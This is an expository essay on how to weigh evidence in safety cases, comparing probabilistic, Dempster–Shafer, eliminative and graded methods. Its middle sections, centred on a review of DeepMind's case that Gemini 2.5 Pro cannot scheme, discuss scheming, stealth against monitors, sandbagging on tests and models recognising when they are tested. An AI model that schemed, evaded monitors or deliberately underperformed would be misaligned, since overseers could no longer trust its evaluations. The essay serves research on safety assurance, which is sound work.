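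Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, present their number as a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion. They avoid estimating how likely a conclusion is when one of its premises is false, since engineers can rarely do this reliably. They report that their method gives sensible results on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples. But a lower limit of this kind tends to fall as an argument gains premises, as the old product rule did, so a low value may only mean that the argument has many premises.

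Neither reply provides the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. A method that avoids known counterexamples is free of certain faults, but its numbers may still be inaccurate. Bloomfield and Rushby need less of this evidence than the earlier authors did, because they don't treat the number as the main reason to approve a system. They would still need some to show that a difference between two arguments' numbers reflects a real difference in safety.

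### Belief and plausibility

Other engineers keep more than one value for each claim. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a reviewer divides a total of 1 into a part for the claim being true, a part for its being false, and a part left unassigned. If she gives 0.6 to a system being safe and 0.1 to its being unsafe, 0.3 is unassigned. Her belief that the system is safe is then 0.6, and the plausibility that it is safe is 0.9, which is 1 minus her belief that it is unsafe. These two values distinguish someone with no evidence, who has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, from someone with plenty of evenly balanced evidence, who may have 0.5 for both.

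Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. In an example that Graydon and Holloway reproduce, an analysis of possible faults gives 0.7 for a claim, 0.1 against and 0.2 unassigned, and testing gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rule multiplies every value from one source by every value from the other. The products that pair a value for the claim with a value against it add up to 0.19. The rule discards these and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is about 0.81 for the claim, 0.11 against and 0.07 unassigned.

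Discarding the conflict can give odd results. Suppose one source gives 0.9 for a claim, another gives 0.9 against it, and each leaves 0.1 unassigned. Combining them gives about 0.47 for, 0.47 against and 0.05 unassigned. The unassigned share has halved even though the sources contradict each other, and a reviewer would want to know why they disagree. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are unsettled.

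Two values also give only a partial order unless someone adds a rule for weighing one against the other. For example, a claim with a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.95 is neither clearly better nor clearly worse supported than one with a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.8. Extra values also don't prevent one hazard from being hidden by others, since the technique in the example with 21 hazards used Dempster–Shafer theory and then took an average.

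### Counting the doubts removed

Another approach counts how many doubts engineers have identified and how many they have removed. Its supporters call it eliminative, or Baconian, after Francis Bacon, who thought investigators should proceed by ruling out alternatives. If engineers have removed eight of ten doubts, they report "eight out of ten". This is not a probability of 80 per cent, because the two remaining doubts may be trivial, or either may be enough to refute the claim.

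Bloomfield and Rushby think such counts can be useful when people make them carefully, but warn that developers can manipulate them. A developer could split one easy doubt into ten slightly different ones and remove them all. Bloomfield and Rushby compare these doubts, or defeaters, to hazards. Engineers judge a hazard analysis by the method's record and how diligently people applied it, not by how many hazards it found.

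Knowing which doubts a safety case removes is more informative than knowing how many. If one case removes every doubt that another removes, and one more, it is at least as good in this respect. Often, though, each case removes a doubt that the other leaves. In the dossier about breaking into computer networks, the experts addressed the possibility that the model had poor tools, and the internal study addressed the possibility that it was hiding its ability. Each item of evidence removes one doubt, but the two may not be equally strong.

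### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, avoid numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They object that a probability doesn't show how good the knowledge behind it is, and that this information gets lost when engineers calculate with the number.

One approach lets engineers call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires four things. The evidence must point consistently in one direction and be large and representative enough to be reliable. Its interpretation must be uncontroversial. The source must be trustworthy, or someone independent must have verified the evidence. The methods must be recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts must have approved them. When the knowledge falls short, engineers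 can still assume the claim is true if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. Otherwise they call it uncertain.

These criteria largely overlap with confirmation, reliability and quantity, but evidence has to meet all of them. A huge number of tests can't make up for an unreliable method, so nobody has to decide how many tests a given amount of reliability is worth.

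If a parent claim requires several subclaims, it is true if they are all true, false if any is false, and otherwise uncertain. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the justification of a step, which plays the role of a sideclaim. Unless the justification is true, the parent claim is uncertain, regardless of the subclaims. This rule handles the worthless hazard list better than multiplication does, because it leaves the claim that the system is safe uncertain.

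Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. They suppose there is strong evidence that the tool matches experts on a set of test photographs. The top claim is still uncertain, because experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. More tests on the same photographs would not resolve this doubt.

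Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a formula with probabilities, but warn against using it because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on real cases. The method's main weakness is that it gives an argument with one small unresolved doubt the same verdict as an argument with 50 serious ones. A reviewer who wants to know which is closer to acceptable has to compare the doubts herself.

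## What happens when the evidence in an AI safety case is weighed?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to grade safety arguments for advanced AI, rated types of argument rather than the evidence in a particular case. It gave each type three separate ratings and offered no formula for combining them.

They explained the main types of argument with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. In a control argument, it is safe because he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, because he does not steal. In a deference argument, it is safe because the head of the security service, whom we have reason to trust, vouches that it is.

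"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" gives sixteen examples of arguments that an AI system is safe and rates each as weak, moderate or strong on practicality, maximum strength and scalability. Practicality is how close the argument is to being usable. Maximum strength is how much confidence it could give at its best. Scalability is how powerful AI systems can become before the argument stops working.

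A type of argument has a maximum strength of "strong" if it could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level by itself, "moderate" if it could do so together with others of similar strength, and "weak" if it can only supplement other arguments. These grades depend on what risk is acceptable. If a regulator lowered the limit from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, a strong argument might become a moderate one even though the evidence was the same.

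Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous abilities as strong on maximum strength, because a developer can show a margin of safety. A model that fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task is probably far from managing the real one. They also rated the tests well for practicality, but weak for scalability, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. No argument was strong on all three ratings.

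They expected developers to rely on inability first and to move towards control as their systems became more powerful. OpenAI's practice in late 2026 fits that forecast. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well.

A rating for maximum strength is only an upper limit. A developer's actual tests may fall far short of it, and someone has to examine the evidence in the particular case to find out.

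### A panel of language models

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put probabilities on the claims in a published template for a cyber misuse case. The template's top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They used Assurance 2.0 and found that it left open the practical questions of where the probabilities should come from and how strong the evidence has to be.

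Some of the probabilities concern what people will do. For example, one claim in the template is that the developer will take the system offline within a day of its safety claim becoming false. To estimate such probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst.

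The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers varied least from round to round.

To validate the panel, the researchers gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers were already known, but the questions had appeared only after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Barrett and colleagues point out that the humans had an advantage, because they could use several months of later news.

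However, good calibration does not require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40 per cent" to every question would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did tend to give less extreme answers than the humans. The questions were also about general world events, so the result is weak evidence of how well the panel judges safety claims.

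The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts that might undermine the template, and repeated the process ten times. The panel gave seven of the doubts a probability between 62 and 73 per cent, including 69 per cent for the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19 per cent to the other doubt, that models might scheme and so defeat attempts to bring out their abilities by further training. The estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points across the ten runs.

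Barrett and colleagues wanted a method that other people could repeat with similar results, and they seem to have found one. But 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and ten runs will repeat those mistakes, so close agreement among the copies is not strong evidence that they are right.

### What 95 per cent confidence requires

In a separate exercise, Barrett and colleagues calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each part of the argument. They used a small fragment of the case, whose main claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That limit allows one day for detecting the attack, five for revising the safety case, and one for shutting the model down.

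The fragment has seven components: three claims (about detection, revision and shutdown), three side-claims that each connect one of these claims to its evidence, and one side-claim that connects the three claims to the conclusion. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. This figure comes from adding the doubts, since seven doubts of 0.71 per cent make 5 per cent. Multiplying the confidences gives almost the same figure, since 0.9927 to the seventh power is 0.95.

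Barrett and colleagues consider such confidence extremely difficult to achieve for any claim in the fragment. A whole safety case would require even more. By the same arithmetic, a case with 70 components would require 99.93 per cent confidence in each.

The language-model panel could not achieve this precision. Each component can have only 0.7 percentage points of doubt, but the panel's estimates typically moved by several points between runs. We also could not establish with 100 test questions whether a forecaster deserves 99.3 per cent confidence. On average, she should get fewer than one wrong, while someone who deserved only 98 per cent confidence should get two wrong, a difference too small to detect.

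The requirement may be stricter than necessary, though. Barrett and colleagues say that both calculations assume the components are independent, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the components are related. The limit is too low when the doubts overlap. For example, the same budget and staff might support detection, revision and shutdown, so a single budget cut could make all three fail. If the doubts overlapped completely, 95 per cent confidence in each component would be enough.

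The developer can also meet the one-week deadline when a stage runs late. If detection took two days but revision took only three, the developer could still take the model offline within the week. The calculation counts this as a failure, so it gives too little confidence in the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should raise a developer's confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the doubt. On a Bayesian view, the answer depends on whether her original confidence already accounted for the doubt. If she had allowed for the chance that monitoring would miss some attacks, evidence that it misses none should raise her confidence. If she had never thought of the problem, the same evidence may only return her confidence to its original level.

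Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting numbers on confidence is hard, but trying to do so can improve a safety case. Steve Barrett then led a group that tried weighing the evidence in a real safety case.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They argued that DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company, even if it had such aims.

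The argument has two parts. The first is the claim that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Situational awareness is usable knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people are monitoring it. The second part is test results, offered as evidence that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If the claim is right, a model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect.

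How strongly the test results support the safety case depends heavily on whether the model must lack both stealth and situational awareness or just one of them. Suppose a reviewer sees a 10 per cent chance that the model is capable of stealth and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that it has situational awareness. Her doubt about safety is 2 per cent if lacking either is enough, but 28 per cent if the model must lack both.

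In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommended requiring evidence that a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. They argued that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do severe harm if its instructions happened to supply the information it needed, and that a model with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

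The review team's six members each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, roughly four months of work in total. One member was Robin Bloomfield, who developed Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby. The team's list of contributions credits him with work on the method and the writing, but not on the investigation.

### Three questions and five grades

Two members of the team weighed the evidence from the tests. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more to be expected if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison that a likelihood ratio expresses. They did this with three questions in mind:

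- Proxy validity: do the tasks reasonably represent the ability that the claim is about?
- Performance: do the results show convincingly that the model does badly on those tasks?
- Transfer: how far do the results support the claim that the model lacks the ability where people actually use it?

They rated the evidence in words, using five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They specify that the grades describe the force of the evidence, not how probable the claims are.

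| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind's researchers used five tests of stealth, and the reviewers thought two of them provided most of the evidence. One requires the model to do something forbidden and conceal it over several steps, and the other requires it to get past an active monitor. A model with the stealth of a highly skilled human should have done much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

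The other three tests contributed less. One is a long strategic task, which a model might fail through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. Another measures whether the model can influence people's decisions unnoticed, which depends on persuasion as well as stealth. In DeepMind's results, models succeeded between 35 and 56 per cent of the time.

The reviewers were not entirely consistent about this test and one other. In one appendix they call both weak evidence about stealth, and in another they call both weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. If they had given likelihood ratios, the difference would have been clear, because a ratio has to be above, below or equal to 1.

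Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness had the same basic form, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a setting. The reviewers estimated that the eleven tests amounted to about three independent ones. If each independent test has a likelihood ratio of 2, eleven would have a combined ratio of 2,048, while three would have a combined ratio of 8.

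The situational awareness tests also mostly covered single sessions. In deployment, a model might gradually learn about its circumstances through memory or documents people give it. OpenAI had a similar problem with its long-running model and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access.

Both sets of evidence were graded "weak" for the deployment claim, but the stealth tests better represent the ability they measure and are no worse on the other two questions. If the two claims can be compared at all, the evidence about stealth is therefore at least as good, which the grades alone don't show.

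### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues gave three reasons for not reporting likelihood ratios as single figures. The probabilities would be highly subjective, the items of evidence overlap, and the main disagreements are about proxy validity and transfer, not about how to add up the evidence precisely.

Words are at least as subjective as probabilities, so the subjectivity of the probabilities is not by itself a reason to prefer words. One reviewer may call a likelihood ratio of 3 "moderate" while another reserves the term for ratios near 10, and neither will notice that they disagree. The overlap between tests is a better reason to use words, because to use numbers the reviewers would have had to estimate the joint probability of the results.

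Doubts about transfer can also go into a likelihood ratio. In a made-up example, the test results have a probability of 90 per cent if the model can't do tasks of this kind and 15 per cent if it can. The likelihood ratio for the narrow claim that it can't do such tasks is then 6.

Now take the broader claim that the model lacks the ability in deployment. Assume that a model without the ability in deployment can't do the tasks either. A model that has the ability in deployment might still be unable to do the tasks, because the tests left out tools, memory or information that it would normally have. If the chance of this is 60 per cent, the probability of the test results for such a model is:

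0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60

The likelihood ratio for the broader claim is 0.90 divided by 0.60, or 1.5. By this measure, the same results support the claim that matters to the developer only a quarter as strongly.

The ratio depends heavily on the figure of 60 per cent, which nobody has measured. At 20 per cent the ratio would be 3, and at 90 per cent about 1.1. In Norton's terms, the reviewers lacked a warranting fact connecting failure on these tasks to inability in deployment. Reporting a single figure such as 1.5 would have presented what was mostly a guess about transfer as a finding about the tests.

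They could have reported a range instead. In this example, the ratio for the broader claim cannot exceed 6, however likely it is that a model with the ability would be unable to do the tasks. The results therefore support the narrow claim at least as strongly as the broader one, and reviewers can know this without agreeing on a figure for transfer. The grades follow the same order, with moderate for the narrow claims and weak for the deployment claims.

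### Useful work, less useful grades

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the process valuable because it made them examine the tests from different angles. But they called the outputs "not directly useful" and recommended the process to other reviewers only if time permits.

The reviewers don't explain this verdict at length, but the rest of the review suggests that the strength of the test results mattered less than whether they could be used in the argument. DeepMind's claim that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth relied on another claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues labelled the evidence for this second claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees.

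The reviewers gave counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and, by one estimate, may have cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary checks without anyone needing stealth.

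The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss would not qualify. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's researchers were writing about deliberate scheming. Still, if an accidental change can get past the checks and do severe harm, a deliberate one could too, perhaps without much stealth. Better evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth would not resolve that objection.

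The top claim was also unclear, because the reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They didn't try to calculate confidence in the claim, because Assurance 2.0 reserves that step for arguments that are already sound. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

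The six members first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Many of their concerns came up at this stage, and structured analysis later developed them. It is therefore hard to say how much the weighing added that an experienced reader would have missed.

The verdict on weighing deserves some attention because one of the method's inventors endorsed it, even though he had reason to hope for a better result. His involvement also makes it less likely that the team misunderstood the method. But the verdict comes from two people who weighed the evidence in one safety case. Grading the tests might have been more useful in a case with a sound argument, where the decision depended on the tests' quality.

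### What DeepMind could reply

DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review does not include a reply from the company, but it contains material that the company could use in one.

DeepMind's researchers had already raised about half of the reviewers' doubts, including the possibility that the model was deliberately underperforming. They had also published their tests for others to use. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

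DeepMind could also object that the reviewers judged the case as though it had to justify a deployment, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. Weak evidence may be a good result for an exploratory study. However, the document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, so readers could reasonably have taken it as part of the reason to think the model was safe.

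The reviewers complained that a model might understand its circumstances but fail the situational awareness tests because it was bad at using tools. DeepMind could answer that a model that can't act on what it knows is less dangerous. That is reasonable for the model as tested, but better software around the model might make up for its weakness with tools, and the evidence would then no longer support the claim.

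DeepMind gives a weaker answer to the doubts it raised itself. Its researchers expected their conclusion to hold in the near future despite these doubts, but the reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. The possibility that a model could deliberately do badly is a particular problem for the tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some situational awareness to do this, which makes the tests least reliable when the claim is false.

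### What developers grade now

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed some of them, including a 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider METR's reviews the closest work to their own, although they themselves had only limited contact with the developer whose case they reviewed.

The verbal ratings in Anthropic's reports describe risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A rating such as "very low" therefore does not show how good the evidence is. A developer could give that rating after excellent tests, or because the harm seemed far-fetched before anyone ran a test.

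The main categories in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) are levels of capability. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This requirement limits the remaining risk but doesn't specify how strong the evidence for the safeguards must be. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

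In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The guidelines cover safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. As The Indian Express reported, they do not cover deployment.

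One of the guidelines is that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a threshold above which the developer must stop. As with the criteria of Hafver and colleagues, good results elsewhere can't make up for crossing the threshold, though someone still has to choose it and decide how to measure recognition.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, judged that full implementation of OpenAI's proposal would put developers far ahead of their present practice, but was unsure that it would be enough.

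By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. At each stage, the company makes a yes-or-no judgement about whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI also says it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training, which could mean more tests, more reliable tests or more favourable results.

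Some proposals for common standards address evidence itself. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could, for example, require developers to report how many of their tests are distinct. This would have shown that DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness were closer to three distinct tests.

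OpenAI's latest proposal again concentrates on capability. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on capability on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

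OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Perplexity would give developers a number to compare, but a common scale is still hard to achieve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't check them because OpenAI calculated them on its internal code.

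## Does a deployment decision need a single ranking?

OpenAI's safety reviews end in a yes-or-no judgement, as most approval decisions do. A reviewer who can't rank two bodies of evidence still has to approve each system or hold it back. One argument for a single scale is that if she approves one system and rejects another, she must think the evidence for the first is better, and so must be using some scale, even an unwritten one.

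The argument is right that her decisions sort cases into two groups, but she can sort them without ranking the cases within each group or the items of evidence within each case.

### Thresholds and ranges

Suppose that deploying a dangerous system would cause a loss of 100 and delaying a safe one would cause a loss of 1. If the probability of danger is p, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 100p for deploying and 1 − p for delaying. Deploying has the lower expected loss when p is below 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

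The evidence about one system puts the probability of danger between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, and the evidence about another puts it between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent. Both ranges lie below the threshold, so the reviewer can approve both. She doesn't need to know which system is safer, and she may not be able to tell, since the ranges overlap.

A third system has a range from 0.4 to 3 per cent, which crosses the threshold, so she needs either more evidence or a rule for such ranges. A cautious rule is to use the upper end, which means not deploying the system. This rule suits safety cases because the developer has the burden of proof.

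If she used the upper end every time, she would have a total order of the three systems, at 0.5, 0.8 and 3 per cent. But this would rank the systems by how dangerous they might be, not by how strong the evidence is. A pocket calculator would rank as safer than all three, even though nobody had tested it for dangerous abilities.

The groups also depend on the costs, even when the evidence stays the same. If deploying a dangerous system cost 150, the threshold would fall to about 0.66 per cent. The first system would still pass, but the second would now fail along with the third. At a cost of 1,000, none would pass.

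A strict Bayesian would object to the ranges and average the possible values into one probability to act on. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the right figure for a system is 0.4 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 2.9 per cent. The average is 0.9 per cent, so she should deploy, but only just, because the expected loss is 0.90 for deploying and 0.99 for not deploying.

However, a further study might reveal which figure is right. She would then deploy if it was 0.4 per cent and delay if it was 2.9 per cent, and her expected cost would fall to 0.51. The study is worth commissioning if it costs less than about 0.39. If her figure were instead 0.9 per cent and no study could change it, further study would be worth nothing. A reviewer who can only choose between deploying and delaying needs just one number, but one who can also ask for more evidence needs to know what that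 number is based on.

### Choosing between tests

A reviewer with money for only one test has to compare the tests before she sees any results. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one test is better than another for every decision.

His answer depends on adding noise, which means changing results at random, regardless of whether the system is dangerous. Suppose a test catches 99 per cent of dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for 30 per cent of safe ones. If a clerk records one result in ten wrongly, at random, his records catch 89 per cent of dangerous systems and give false alarms for 34 per cent of safe ones. Nobody should prefer the clerk's records to the original results, whatever they have to decide.

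Blackwell proved that one test is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if someone could obtain the second by adding noise to the first (*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, 2026). The "if" half holds because anyone with the first test's results could add the noise herself, so she can always do at least as well as someone with the second's.

The other half is harder to prove, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does so with geometry. Each test lets a decision-maker follow certain policies, such as deploying 70 per cent of safe systems and 1 per cent of dangerous ones. If the second test is not a noisy version of the first, it allows some policy that the first does not. The first test's policies form a shape without dents, so a flat boundary can separate them from the extra policy. The slope of that boundary gives weights for the two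 possible mistakes, deploying a dangerous system and rejecting a safe one, under which the second test is better.

If neither test is a noisy version of the other, which one is better depends on the decision. Suppose 10 per cent of systems are dangerous. Test A, described above, catches 99 per cent of dangerous systems, with a 30 per cent false alarm rate. Test B catches 80 per cent, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The table gives the lowest expected loss per system if holding back a safe system counts as a loss of 1.

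| Cost of deploying a dangerous system | No test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

If a missed danger counts as a loss of 100, test A has an average loss of 0.37, with 0.10 from misses and 0.27 from false alarms. Test B misses so many dangerous systems that a system that passes still has a 2.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is above the threshold, so the reviewer would hold back every system whatever the result, and test B is no better than no test.

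When the loss from a missed danger is only 2, test A is the useless one. After one of its alarms, the chance of danger is 27 per cent. With these losses, she should deploy any system whose chance of danger is below a third, so she would deploy every system despite the alarms. Test B's alarms are much more likely to be right, and following them reduces the expected loss to 0.049. The two tests are equally good when the loss from a missed danger is about 14.

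*Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states that if one decision-maker strictly prefers the first of two tests and another strictly prefers the second, neither test can be a noisy version of the other. Blackwell's order is therefore partial, and *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls it "quite demanding" because it leaves many tests unranked.

Economists have proposed orders that rank more pairs. One is the Lehmann order, which covers only decisions in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains. Choosing stricter safeguards for more dangerous systems is a decision of this kind. Every decision in the table is too, so the Lehmann order can't rank A and B either. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) offers another order, which compares some tests that Blackwell's does not. But any order that put A strictly above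 B, or B strictly above A, would be wrong for somebody in the table.

Ranking is easier once the results are in. If a system passes both tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 70 for test A's result and about 5 for test B's. Test A's pass is therefore stronger evidence of safety whatever the costs, even though test B may have been the better test to commission.

Leaving aside the time and money the tests take, having both results is never worse than having one, because the reviewer could ignore the second. This holds even in Littlewood and Wright's example, where a successful verification lowered confidence in a system that had passed its tests. The reviewer ends up less confident, but by her own probabilities she makes better decisions on average.

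### A single scale in medicine

Doctors and health agencies also have to make yes-or-no decisions, and many use a scale called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024).

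Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a newer series on the method, keeps these starting levels. Reviewers then look for five problems:

- The studies may be biased.
- Their results may conflict for no clear reason.
- They may have covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question.
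- The estimate may be imprecise.
- Unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

Reviewers usually lower the evidence by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. They can also raise the level, mainly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is large, grows with the dose, or would have been hidden by the likely biases.

Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins gets a high grade. The evidence about clots in surface veins gets a moderate grade, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase. The evidence about swelling gets a low grade, because the researchers used an unvalidated, unblinded measure.

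GRADE avoids some of the difficulties of ranking because reviewers grade all the evidence for one outcome together, so they don't have to rank individual studies. The grade also describes how close the estimated effect is likely to be to the truth, whether or not the estimate favors the treatment, so strong evidence that a treatment does nothing can get a high grade.

The GRADE rules do help people agree. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the rules. The reliability of the ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group's members, where 1 is perfect agreement.

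Everyone in that study had completed two training exercises. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found less agreement when experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. Kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.44 for the overall grade in one review and 0.18 in another. They could not calculate it for the third, where the two raters agreed 58 per cent of the time. For precision, kappa was only about 0.2 in all three. Some raters also gave a "low" grade whenever there was any evidence, and kept "very low" for outcomes with none.

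Raters found precision difficult to judge partly because they had no agreed threshold for an effect that matters to patients. *Core GRADE 2* now asks users to choose one. Suppose a drug is estimated to shorten an illness by two days, with a plausible range from half a day to three and a half days. The whole range is above zero, so the grade does not fall if the question is whether the drug has any effect. It does fall if the question is whether the drug saves at least one day, because the range includes savings of less than a day. Even a general scale of certainty therefore depends on what someone wants to decide.

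A GRADE level can also hide differences that matter. Two bodies of evidence may both get "moderate", one because the trials were small and the other because they were biased. More patients would fix the first problem but not the second. Randomised trials with five serious problems get the same "very low" grade as non-randomised studies with only one.

GRADE avoids the difficulty that Arrow's theorem raises because each problem lowers the rating by a certain number of levels, but someone had to choose those numbers. The starting levels also reflect the fact that medical studies without randomisation often compare groups of patients who differed from the outset. Nobody has established a comparable starting order for automated runs, expert attempts and internal studies of AI models.

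### Two scales for climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for the probability of a finding and the quality of the support for it (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*).

The IPCC's "likelihood" is the probability of an outcome, which differs from the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem. The IPCC expresses it in seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent). Its "confidence" is a judgement, from very low to very high, about the evidence, how consistent it is and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. They also tell scientists not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability, so readers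 can tell evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence.

To judge confidence, scientists describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises as either improves. The guidance in effect permits a partial order, because it doesn't specify whether robust evidence with low agreement warrants more confidence than limited evidence with high agreement. It also lets scientists report the two descriptions without assigning a level of confidence.

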